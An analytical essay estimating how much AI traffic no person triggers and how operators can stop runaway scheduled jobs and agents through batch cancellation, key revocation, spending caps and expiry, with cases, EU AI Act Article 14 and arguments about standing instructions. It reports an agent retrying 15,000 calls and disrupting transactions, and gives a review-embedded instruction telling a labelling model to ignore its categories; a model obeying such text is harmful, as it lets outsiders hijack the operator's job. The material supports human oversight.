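The API's traffic grew from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo's table of Alphabet's results. If the total kept growing at the previous year's rate, it would have been about 6 quadrillion tokens a month by late September, and the API's share would have been about 23 percent. Dividing the new API figure by the total from May would give 43 percent, but that would be a mistake because the two figures are from different months.

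People's own use was growing too, so fast growth on the API doesn't by itself mean that software is replacing people as the source of calls. Daily requests in the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold in the year to May, while its monthly users went from 400 million to over 900 million, so the average user was sending about three times as many requests.

The API's share is also an imperfect measure of calls that no person triggers. Many of Google's API customers run their own chat products, where a person can be waiting for the reply. In May, Google also announced several products outside the API that work without a person prompting them each time. The agent Gemini Spark runs on Google's computers around the clock, "information agents" in Search monitor a subject in the background, and Daily Brief prepares a digest of the user's inbox and calendar every morning.

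Pichai also said that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day. If such a company has 100,000 employees, each one's share is 10 million tokens a day, which would take about 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. This doesn't prove that no person is behind the calls, because most of the tokens may be input. If only 1 percent are output, each employee's share of the answers would take five hours to read. It's unlikely that all the employees spend five hours a day reading a model's answers, but it's possible, and if customers use the company's products, the answers could be spread over many more readers.

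Google's own developers account for a smaller share of the traffic. Their AI tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion a day by May, or about 3 percent of the total. That figure covers only developer tools, and a laboratory's training runs and evaluations could easily use more.

### A weighted estimate

All AI traffic can be divided into four parts: products that people use directly, calls that customers send through an API, the laboratories' internal use, and models that companies run on their own machines. The share with no person behind it is then a weighted sum:

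total share = sum over the four parts of (part's share of all tokens × fraction of its tokens in calls that no person triggers)

Coding agents such as Codex count as product traffic when people use them through a subscription. OpenRouter counts as API traffic, but adding its tokens to those of Google or OpenAI would count the same tokens twice, because it passes its customers' requests on to them.

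In the table, the first number in each cell is the part's weight and the second is the fraction with no person behind it.

| Part of the traffic | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products people use directly | 65% × 10% | 45% × 25% | 30% × 50% |
| API | 25% × 55% | 35% × 75% | 45% × 90% |
| Laboratories' internal use | 5% × 80% | 10% × 95% | 15% × 98% |
| Self-hosted models | 5% × 50% | 10% × 80% | 10% × 90% |
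| **Total with no person behind the call** | **27%** | **55%** | **79%** |

Most of these numbers are guesses, some better than others. The weights in the low case are close to Google's, with a quarter of the tokens going through the API. Google is probably unusual, because its AI summaries in Search have more than 2.5 billion users a month, and a person's search triggers most of those summaries. If SaaStr's figure is right, the world was using about 12 quadrillion tokens a month in June, so Google's 3.2 quadrillion was roughly a quarter. The middle case assumes API and internal use make up a larger share of the other three quarters than of Google's tokens.

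The middle case puts the share of API tokens with no person behind them at 75 percent, close to OpenRouter's 76 percent. The low case uses a smaller share to allow for the many chat products that run on other providers' APIs. The 25 percent for products is a guess at how much of their traffic comes from agents' later steps and scheduled tasks. For self-hosted models, both numbers in every case are guesses based only on the assumption that a company rarely sets up its own machines just to let its staff chat.

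The total depends most on the guess about products. Raising that guess from 25 to 35 percent in the middle case raises the total by 4.5 points, while a 30-point error in the figure for self-hosted models would change the total by only 3 points. One company could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many of the tokens in its consumer products come from calls triggered by a user's own message or click.

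The range is too wide to conclude that most AI traffic has no person behind it, although that is somewhat more likely than not when traffic is measured in tokens. A share near zero is much easier to rule out. OpenRouter's agentic keys used about 600 trillion tokens in October alone, and agents can't use that many without sending a great many calls that no one triggers. The share would not be near zero even if a person had started every call everywhere else.

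Software's share is smaller when measured by output tokens alone. In the middle case, software's calls account for 55 percent of all tokens, but they would account for only 9 percent of output if the proportion of output in software's calls matched that of OpenRouter's agentic keys and the proportion in people's calls matched that of its human keys. That is probably too low, since some programs have models write a lot, such as training data for other models. If output were 5 percent of the tokens in software's calls, software would account for 34 percent of all output, still less than people would.

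The share of calls with no person behind them depends heavily on jobs made up of many small calls, which add little to the token total. Labelling the online shop's 2 million reviews used about 620 million tokens. A coding agent averaging 50,000 tokens per step would use that many in 12,400 calls, so the labelling job made more than a hundred times as many calls for the same number of tokens.

Suppose, in the middle case, that a call with a person behind it averages 4,000 tokens, an agent's step 30,000 and a labelling call 310. About 31 percent of calls then have no person behind them if labelling is 1 percent of all tokens, and 61 percent if it is 5 percent. The difference between 1 and 5 percent would be hard to notice on a chart of tokens, so a share of calls estimated from token data is hardly worth quoting without the call lengths.

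### Web bot traffic

The share of web traffic that comes from bots differs from the share of AI calls with no person behind them, because web traffic consists of requests to websites rather than to models. Companies that protect websites can measure the bot share, and people sometimes use it to estimate the share of AI calls.

Bot traffic includes requests from many bots that never use a language model. A program that checks a competitor's prices can load a million pages a day with a few lines of ordinary code. A crawler that collects text for training a model can also do so without making any AI calls.

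Counting web visits also causes the opposite error, because it misses AI calls made without visiting a website. It misses all 400 calls that the gas company's nightly program makes, and most of the calls inside a coding agent's loop or between a model and its grader.

Even when an agent browses the web, the number of model calls it makes doesn't match the number of requests websites receive. Suppose a personal agent makes 12 model calls while it looks for a kettle and opens 40 pages. If each page loads 80 files, the shops' servers receive 3,200 requests. Another agent might make 200 calls while processing one page. A rise in bot traffic could therefore mean more AI calls, or only that agents are opening more pages per call.

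## Stopping calls that no person starts

The gas company clerk's calls stop when the clerk goes home, but the nightly job keeps sending calls until somebody cancels the standing instruction. That person has to know the job exists, find out where it runs and have permission to change it.

A clerk who gets nonsense back from the model stops asking, but a program that gets 400 nonsensical summaries stores them and sends another 400 requests the next night, unless somebody wrote a check into it.

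An operator who knows about the job can stop it in several ways, but the narrow ones can miss some of the calls and the broad ones also stop useful work.

### Ending a run or a batch

Whoever started an agent can usually end its run with a stop button or a key press, and an administrator can shut down the program on the server. That program then sends no more calls. A call the provider has already accepted may still finish and be billed, but one call rarely matters. Half-finished work is a bigger problem. For example, an agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both or in neither.

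Ending a run also may not stop calls that the run has already set up. A sub-agent running as a separate program may keep running after its parent stops, and a follow-up that the agent scheduled for 4 a.m. will still start then. Many servers also have software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, and it may restart the run that someone has just ended.

Shutting down the gas company's program at 2:05 a.m. doesn't stop a batch it has already submitted, because those calls are now in the provider's queue. Someone has to send a separate request to cancel the batch, using a working key. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, the batch can then take up to ten minutes to stop. Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch* warns that some in-progress requests can't be interrupted, so cancelling a batch may not stop any of its requests. Anthropic doesn't charge for requests it had not yet sent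 to the model.

Most of Anthropic's batches finish within an hour, so a supervisor who arrives at nine will usually find nothing left to cancel. Cancelling helps more with a long job such as the online shop's 2 million reviews, which needed 40 files. The operator has to stop the program before cancelling, because otherwise it may submit the remaining files, or treat the cancelled one as a failure and send it again.

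### Disabling the schedule

The most precise way to stop a standing job is to remove the instruction that starts it. On a Linux server, the owner of the schedule entry or an administrator can delete the line, or put a `#` in front of it so the scheduler ignores it. The change takes effect within about a minute and doesn't affect the server's other jobs. A run that has already started continues to the end.

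Finding the right line in the schedule is the hard part of stopping a scheduled job. If an administrator copied all 300 entries to a new server and left the old server on, the job is scheduled on both, and deleting one entry won't stop it. Jobs triggered by events may have no schedule entry. For example, to stop software that drafts replies to customers' emails, somebody has to disconnect it from the inbox, and somebody else then has to write the replies.

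### Revoking the key

An operator who can't find a job's schedule can still disable the API key that the job uses. The job will still start on schedule, but the provider will reject its calls.

An operator can disable or delete an API key, but deletion is permanent, according to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*. Disabling is safer when the operator isn't sure what else depends on the key. Software can also disable a key by sending the request described in Anthropic's *Update API Key*, which changes the key's status to inactive. A monitoring program could use this request to cut off a job that suddenly sends fifty times its usual number of calls.

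Software can keep making calls after its key is revoked. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials by the security company Aikido. In each trial, the testers created a Google key, deleted it and kept sending requests until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes, and for almost 23 minutes in the longest trial. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. A newer type of Gemini key stopped working in about a minute, and service account keys in about five seconds.

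Google at first declined to fix the delay but reopened the report as a top-priority bug on May 22, 2026, so the delay may be shorter now. A job sending 10 calls a second could make 9,600 more attempts in 16 minutes.

Revoking a key stops every program that uses it. If the clerks' chat tool shares a key with the nightly job, the clerks lose their tool too, so an operator may well hesitate to revoke the key during the working day. A batch that has already been submitted presumably keeps running after the key is revoked, at least at Anthropic, where a batch belongs to a *workspace* (a section of the customer's account with its own keys and limits). The operator should therefore cancel the batch before revoking the key.

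According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a personal key stops working when the company removes its owner from the organization. A service account's key keeps working after the person who created it leaves, as does an older kind of workspace key that has no owner. Companies have good reason to prefer keys that keep working, because they don't want the billing system to fail whenever a programmer resigns. But with such a key, a job can also keep running after everyone who knows about it has left.

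An administrator who can't tell which key a job uses can archive the workspace, which deactivates every key in it. Archiving can't be undone, and Anthropic doesn't allow it for the default workspace, where many small companies probably keep everything.

### Spending limits that block and limits that warn

Some spending limits block calls, while others only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a spend alert, which sends a notification while calls continue, and a hard limit, which makes further calls fail with an error. The hard limit works only if someone with the right permissions has both entered an amount and switched on enforcement.

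OpenAI has changed how its spending limits work more than once, so a customer could easily be wrong about which kind of limit they have. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly limit for projects because OpenAI promised to reject requests beyond it. A forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes later wording that lets requests over the budget continue "without interruption". OpenAI brought hard limits back on July 22, 2026, according to Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026).

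Google has two similar controls. *Manage spend cap budgets* describes the one for Google Cloud, and *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announces a cap in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. The table compares the main options.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | A notification goes out and calls continue | Unlimited |
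| OpenAI hard limit | Calls fail for the project or the whole organization | Slight |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project pauses, but calls under way finish | Whatever the service spends before the cap takes effect |
| Gemini cap in AI Studio | The project's Gemini calls pause | About ten minutes of spending |
| Anthropic workspace limit | The workspace reaches its cap for the month | Batches may go slightly over |

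Anthropic offers email notifications separately from its workspace limit, and the limit isn't available for the default workspace.

A hard limit can stop useful calls along with faulty ones. OpenAI warns that it can interrupt "production traffic", meaning the services a company's customers are using. The limit also doesn't fix whatever is causing the faulty calls. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* says retrying won't restore access, but a program with a crude retry rule may keep trying all month.

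The caps also lift automatically, OpenAI's with the next monthly cycle and Google Cloud's on the first of the month. If a faulty job reaches its cap on the 20th and nobody investigates, it will stop for ten days and then start again. If somebody lifts Google's cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. Moving the project to another billing account removes the cap.

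A spending cap is a poor way to limit the number of calls. Labeling 576,000 reviews, one per call, would cost about $20 at GPT-6 Luna's standard price. The same number of coding-agent steps, at 50,000 mostly cached tokens each, would cost about $14,700 on Claude Sonnet 5. A $100 cap would stop the coding agent within a few thousand steps, but the review job could run all night without reaching it.

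### Having the provider suspend the account

The provider can suspend an entire account, but customers usually can't do this themselves. Anthropic's *What should I do if I suspect my API key has been compromised* advises revoking the key first and contacting support if suspicious activity continues, so how fast an account is suspended depends on how quickly support replies. Suspension also cuts off everything the company does through that account, so it makes sense mainly when the operator can't tell which key or job is responsible, or when a thief controls the account itself.

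A provider can also limit an account without being asked. OpenAI caps each organization's monthly usage, separately from any limit the customer sets. However, it automatically moves customers to tiers with higher caps as they spend more, so a faulty job that the cap would have stopped in January may not be stopped in June.

### Measures set in advance

Of the methods so far, only a hard spending limit set in advance works without somebody noticing. Other measures can also be set in advance to stop a job if nobody acts.

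One way is to give each job an expiry date. A programmer can have a scheduled job check the date when it starts and exit if nobody has renewed it in the past 90 days. Keys can expire too. The *API key expiration policy* at Mistral, a French AI company, lets an administrator set a maximum lifetime for new keys but doesn't affect existing ones, so it misses the oldest and least understood jobs. Expiry also stops jobs that people still need. If the gas company's pressure labels expire because the person who should have renewed them is on holiday, a fault at a station could go unnoticed. Such a job needs a warning well before the date and someone to receive it.

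Stopping these calls requires a named owner. Anthropic records whether each key acts as a user, a service account or neither, and an administrator could start by looking for keys that are neither. A service account isn't a person, so the company also has to keep its own record of who is responsible for each one and update it when that person leaves.

Giving each job its own key lets an operator stop one job without disturbing the rest. A job with its own project or workspace can also have its own spending limit. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces by default, which is enough for most companies but not for one with 300 scheduled jobs. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway for programmers who share one credential. It tracks each person's spending and rejects further calls from anyone who exceeds their cap.

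Agents also need a step limit, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps they will take. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends capping steps and retries in the agent's own loop, capping tokens at a gateway, and putting each tool behind a *circuit breaker*, which is code that stops calling a tool after it has failed several times. Bertram advises against releasing an agent "until you can name the token ceiling it will stop at".

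### One faulty night

Suppose the online shop's labelling program sends its calls one at a time and normally makes 5,000 a night. On a Tuesday, a programmer introduces a bug, so the program no longer records which reviews it has finished. When it reaches the end of the list, it starts again. It sends 10 calls a second from 5 p.m., just as the office empties, until someone notices at 9 a.m.:

10 calls per second × 16 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 576,000 calls

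A spend alert might send an email at 6 p.m., but the total would be the same if nobody read it before morning. A cap of 20,000 calls would stop the job after about 33 minutes. That cap is four times the normal number, which leaves room for a busy day after a sale, but it would still prevent more than 96 percent of the faulty calls.

If the cap applies to each calendar day, the count resets at midnight and the job sends another 20,000 calls. If the faulty program keeps the count and resets it at every restart, the cap may never take effect, so it is better to count the calls somewhere else, such as at a gateway.

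A limit on the rate of calls helps less. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to restrict a project's use of a model over time. At 60 calls a minute, the job would still send 57,600 calls by morning, and its normal 5,000 calls would take 83 minutes instead of eight. The lower rate would give people more time to notice the extra calls.

### Runaway jobs and stolen keys

The reported cases follow the same pattern, although many of the accounts are second-hand or come from the person who had to pay. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An unnamed financial company had an agent that corrected discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than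 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. At that average rate, a limit of 1,000 calls would have stopped it in about four minutes, after roughly $3,300. The agent also disrupted live transactions, and a limit on calls would not have reversed any disruption already caused.

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the billing company Maxio, lost much less. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in August that Jenkins found an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that he had set his prepaid balance to add another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so it didn't limit the loss as a prepaid balance normally would. Jenkins found the loss annoying but thought the agent's efficiency was worth it.

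Stolen keys have led to larger bills. Keys often leak because a developer accidentally publishes one, for example in code on GitHub, as Anthropic's *API key best practices* warns. In February 2026, somebody apparently used a key belonging to a three-developer startup in Mexico to make $82,314 worth of Gemini calls in two days. The startup normally spent about $180 a month, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. The figures come from a post by one of the developers, who said Google had not offered to reduce the bill, as Maruccia also reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

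If the thief spent at a constant rate for 48 hours, the rate was about $1,700 an hour. A $500 cap that stopped calls ten minutes after spending reached the limit would have let through about $290 more, for a total of about $800.

A contributor to another forum thread, *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, reported a bill of $6,909 for about a month of calls that an unknown user made with a key the contributor had created in a training session. The user sent more than a billion requests, of which Google rejected 99 percent. The bill came from the remaining 1 percent. Google's support staff told the customer that such use generally counts as "valid usage" unless Google caused it. The owner of a stolen key doesn't start the thief's calls, but is best placed to stop them and may have to pay for them.

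A spending cap can also reveal calls that nobody knew about. In *Your Gemini API services paused due to spend caps*, Alex described getting an email that a project had gone over its limit, although Alex had not used the project for some time. Alex deleted the key and removed the billing account without knowing whether a thief or a forgotten program had made the calls.

None of these accounts describes a cheap job that ran for years after everyone had forgotten it, but such jobs may not be rare. People find runaway jobs mainly through their bills, and a job costing nine cents a night is unlikely to make the news.

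### Where a provider's controls end

A provider can stop only the calls that reach its own service. Torii points out that Amazon can cap a run on its own platform but can't see what the same team does with Gemini. A company that uses three providers therefore has to set three caps, and its total spending can reach their sum. Some programs switch to a second provider when the first rejects a call, so a cap at the first can move the traffic to the second.

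A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own machines has no outside provider that can revoke a key or suspend an account. It also isn't billed for each call, so it doesn't get the most common warning of a runaway job. The company can still stop the program, disable the schedule or switch off the machine, and it can put its own gateway in front of the model to count calls. Someone has to set up that gateway, whereas a customer of OpenAI or Google can enter a limit on a settings page. The model's developer can't help, because it has no control over a copy on someone else's computer.

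### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

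The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for listed uses, such as assessing job applicants or deciding who can get credit, with exceptions for some minor tasks. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Labelling kettle reviews and summarizing complaints about gas bills are in neither group.

The gas company's pressure labels could well be high-risk, because the list includes safety components in the supply of gas, and the Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A stop button alone wouldn't be enough, because halting the labelling would hardly leave a safe state if nobody looked at the readings from the 120 stations. The company would also need a simple alarm that sounds when pressure leaves a fixed range, or an engineer to read the figures.

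Article 14 doesn't require a person to start each use of a system, let alone each call. A nightly job could comply with nobody present at 2 a.m., provided that someone had the means and authority to oversee and interrupt it. (Whether having that power amounts to starting the calls is a separate dispute.)

These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly or a public authority uses them. A private company's existing standing job could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 14.

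## Does a standing instruction count as starting the call?

An employee once added a line to the gas company's schedule, and a program now sends about 400 complaints to a model at 2 a.m. every night. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the employee starts tonight's calls. Ordinary English allows either answer. Someone who sets an alarm clock in a sense wakes themselves up, but they are asleep when it rings.

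The claim was meant to identify a person who can see what goes into a call and can stop it, so it makes sense to check whether the person identified by any answer could do either.

One can answer yes, no, or that a person starts the job but not the calls. Nobody seems to have defended any of these answers in print for scheduled calls, so each is partly reconstructed from similar positions taken by writers, companies and a court.

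### Yes, because somebody decided and somebody answers for it

Every chain of calls starts with a person, and a delay between a decision and its effect doesn't change who acted. A poacher who sets a snare on Monday is still responsible for the rabbit it catches on Thursday. The gas company's employee wanted summaries every night, chose the hour and wrote the question, and the scheduler only held the call until that hour.

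An American appeals court took a similar view of an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the shop. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court found the case close but granted an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026.

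On August 4, Judge Smith (2026), writing for three judges of the Ninth Circuit, lifted the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity might still have gained access by using the tool, but Smith thought Amazon was unlikely to prove it. The browser on the user's own computer requests Amazon's pages, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers directly, so the user is the one accessing them, with the Assistant's help.

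Amazon had argued that the Assistant works autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, which would make its actions Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Smith found that neither side's main precedent fitted well, and found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. On Amazon's reading, ordinary users could be guilty of helping Perplexity break in, and Smith doubted that Congress intended that.

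The ruling concerns only "access" under these two laws, on the evidence so far. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for what the Assistant does, and whether evidence of closer control over the Assistant would change the result. The court also disclaimed any attempt to create a legal regime for agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused to reconsider on September 10. According to Everything-PR, the case now returns to the district court.

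The ruling supports the yes answer less than it seems to. The user in Smith's description has just asked the Assistant for something, and the opinion doesn't cover tasks that repeat. If someone scheduled an agent to shop every week, a court would have to decide whether the user was still the one visiting the shop in week forty. The law's "whoever" also includes companies, so the "person" who accesses a computer needn't be human. And the question before the court was who enters Amazon's computers, so Smith had no reason to decide who makes the Assistant's calls to a model, which presumably go to Perplexity with the screenshots.

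Providers' contracts assign responsibility for the calls themselves. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers makes the customer responsible for all activities under its account, including those of people who reach the model through the customer's own application. Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar clause, as do its terms for schools. ConductAtlas, which tracks such contracts, quotes another clause from Anthropic's consumer terms that makes users responsible for "all Actions", meaning things the service does on their behalf. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, do the same for agents. OpenAI also counts each scheduled run of ChatGPT agent against the user's monthly message limit, just like a request the user typed.

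These clauses assign responsibility regardless of who acted. On a plain reading, "all activity" includes calls a thief makes with a stolen key, which the owner didn't start. Someone defending the yes answer can fairly reply that the thief is also a person, so a human did start the calls, though not the one held responsible. But then the yes answer has to rest on the original decision, without support from the contract.

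### No, because nobody can decline the call

On one view, a person starts a call only if they are in a position to decline it. Suppose one of tonight's complaints contains a page of the customer's medical history. A clerk about to paste the complaint into a chat window might hesitate, delete that page, or not send the complaint. The program sends it automatically. The employee could have declined to set up the job, but nobody has had a chance to decline this particular call.

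The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doesn't discuss what counts as starting a call, but does explain why people give up that position. Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, which limits how much you can gain by speeding up only some of the steps in a process:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time taken by the steps you leave alone)

In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed. If a clerk at the gas company takes 20 seconds to check each request and the model takes 5 to answer it, an instant model would make the work only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the clerk would make it 5 times as fast. If the model took 1 second, removing the clerk would make the work 21 times as fast.

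Human involvement may also stop improving the results. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a similar commercial reason, that users want agents.

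It's less clear that this argument covers the online shop's labelling job, where the model doesn't choose its own actions. Nobody is waiting for the labels, so the delay from a human check would hardly matter, but the wages would. Paying a person $15 an hour to read the 2 million reviews would cost about $125,000, and the model does the job for $35. That saving is ample reason to replace the person with a model, but it doesn't justify using an agent. An agent that made five calls to investigate each review would cost roughly five times as much and be harder to test. Branwen's other main argument is that systems reason and learn better when they can choose their own actions, but that would help little when the task is to pick one of a few categories.

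So economic pressure can explain why nobody is at the keyboard in both cases, but it leads to a model making the decisions only when the software is an agent. The labelling program doesn't decide to send a call, just as an alarm clock doesn't decide to ring. The argument for answering "no" is therefore safer if it relies on the fact that nobody could decline the call, without also claiming that the software chose to make it.

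An employee who remembers the job could cancel it any afternoon, so leaving it running is a choice of sorts. But the employee can only accept or refuse all of that night's complaints together, before anyone has read them, and so cannot hold back the one with the medical history.

### Yes for the job, no for the calls

Perhaps the employee started the job, and the job makes the calls. Drexler predicts a similar division between the decisions people keep and those they hand over to AI. In financial trading or missile guidance, the need for speed favors letting the system act directly. Long-term strategy leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategy. On a much smaller scale, the employee who sets up a nightly job chooses what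 to run and hands over the individual calls.

That helps oversight only if the job has limits, because otherwise the employee can't know what they are agreeing to. Drexler's services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". LessWrong's definition contrasts them with agents that pursue open-ended goals over an unbounded period. In translation, one of Drexler's examples, the task ends once the text has been translated.

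The shop's original labelling job meets this standard. Before starting it, the employee can work out how many calls it will make, what they will cost and roughly when they will finish. Because all the reviews already exist, the employee can also test the model on a random sample. By a common rule of thumb, if a sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 divided by the sample size. If the model labels all 300 reviews in a sample correctly, that suggests fewer than 1 percent of all the labels will be wrong. That could still be almost 20,000 labels, but the employee can take this into account before giving the instruction.

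The nightly version only partly meets the standard. Each call and each night's run of 5,000 reviews are bounded, but the schedule has no end. The employee also can't sample reviews that customers haven't written yet. If the shop starts selling electric heaters, there may be no suitable category for a review that says "smells of burning".

Drexler's standard allows this because it applies to the service, not to whoever keeps requesting it. Drexler even thinks it natural for organizations or AI agents that use bounded services to pursue goals such as acquiring resources, though these goals would only get in the way if the services themselves had them. A company that wants a bounded job therefore has to limit the schedule too, with an end date or a maximum number of calls.

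Such limits can become a formality. If the gas company required someone to renew each of its 300 scheduled jobs every 90 days, it would need about 1,200 renewals a year, or five every working day. Anyone who received that many reminders would soon approve them without looking. Branwen sees signs that the pressure of work is similarly turning the people who oversee US military drones into rubber stamps. The company could reduce the problem by allowing longer periods for jobs whose mistakes do little harm, and by sending each reminder to someone who uses the results, such as an engineer who relies on the pressure labels and so has a reason to check them.

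### A standing order, a labelling job and an agent

Suppose a tenant tells a bank to pay the landlord $900 on the first of every month. Few people would deny that the tenant pays the rent, even though the bank's computer sends the money while the tenant is asleep. This is a problem for the view that a standing instruction doesn't count as starting the call, which seems to imply that the tenant doesn't make the June payment. Defenders of that view can reply that the tenant had nothing new to decline in June, because the landlord, the amount and the date were settled in advance, so agreeing once was as good as agreeing every month.

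The table compares this payment with the shop's nightly job and with an agent that schedules its own next run.

| | Bank standing order | Nightly labelling job | Self-scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person settles | Payee, amount and date | Question, categories and time | A general aim |
| What can change each time | Nothing | The reviews and their labels | The prompt, the steps and the timing |
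| "Yes" | The tenant makes each payment | The employee makes each call | The user makes each call |
| "No" | Nobody starts the June payment, but nobody needs to | Nobody starts tonight's calls | The model starts the next run |
| "The job, not the calls" | The tenant started a narrow arrangement | The employee started a job that needs an end date | The user started something without a fixed scope |

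The nightly job is more like a direct debit, which lets a company collect whatever amount the customer owes. British banks guarantee direct debit customers advance notice of changes and a refund if there is a mistake. Customers presumably want that protection because they haven't agreed to each amount. The shop's employee has given a similarly open permission, but gets no notice before an unusual batch and can't get a refund for a wrong label.

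Suppose a clerk tells an agent to monitor complaints from one district, and by the thirtieth run the agent is comparing boiler manufacturers. Under OpenAI's terms, the clerk or the company that holds the account remains responsible. But the clerk didn't choose what these calls contained or how many there were, so it's hard to see what part of the thirtieth run the clerk started.

The best argument that a standing instruction counts as starting the call is probably that the clerk chose to delegate, much as a manager does by hiring someone. But a manager can be responsible for an employee's letters without having started each one. Anyone who makes this comparison has also largely given up the idea that the agent is only a tool. Treating the agent's work as one job doesn't fully solve the problem either, because with a limit of fifty runs, the clerk would know when the work will end but not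 what it will be about.

### Is responsibility enough for oversight?

OpenAI's terms treat responsibility and oversight as separate duties. One clause makes the user responsible for what an agent does. Another requires the user to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. For purchases, the user must also monitor their accounts and report errors promptly. These requirements would be unnecessary if being responsible already guaranteed oversight, although contracts often contain redundant terms.

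People who answer yes can argue that responsibility leads to oversight, because people watch what they may have to pay for. This works well when the possible loss is large and the person who would bear it knows about the job. It works badly when the job costs nine cents a night, or when a company owns the account and the only employee who understood the job has left.

Responsibility can also fall on someone with little control. The Ninth Circuit decided that the user accesses Amazon, although Perplexity's servers send the instructions for moving around the site. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, and that their ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according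 to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The group's members have their own interests in the matter, but in other cases too, the person the law treats as acting may not be the one who could have stopped a particular step.

### Must the person foresee the content?

The shop's employee sets up the labelling job because nobody knows what customers will write, just as a gardener puts out a rain gauge to find out how much rain falls. If starting a call required foreseeing its content, hardly anyone who measures or records something automatically could be said to have started the measurement or recording. This seems to be the strongest argument for answering yes, at least for fixed pipelines.

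The comparison fails in one respect because rain can't change how the gauge works. A review can contain text meant for the model, such as an instruction to ignore the categories and label the review "happy". If the model follows it, the customer has changed what the employee's job does. The employee may have foreseen that reviews would vary, but not that one could change the job.

It may matter more whether the employee can foresee the possible results. If the software accepts only seven labels, even a malicious review can only produce one of the seven. The same applies when the output has consequences. The gas company's automatic refunds are all under $50, so even if the model is wrong about all 400 complaints, the company loses less than $20,000 that night. The employee can work that out before seeing any complaints and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A self-scheduling agent that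 can send email and run commands has too many possible results for the employee to do this.

### How long does an instruction stay live?

The simplest rule is that an instruction lasts until somebody withdraws it, which anyone with the records can check. But suppose the tenant moves out and forgets about the standing order. After two years, the former landlord has received $21,600. The bank can fairly say that the tenant made those payments, but the tenant wasn't overseeing them. The tenant could have predicted every payment to the dollar, but that didn't help because the instruction no longer fit the tenant's circumstances.

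Under a stricter rule, an instruction would last only as long as the person who gave it would give it again. This is closer to the reason for wanting a human decision, but a schedule entry doesn't show whether the person would still give the instruction. If they have left the company, there may be nobody to ask. An end date is a rough substitute, since someone then has to decide at least occasionally whether to renew the instruction.

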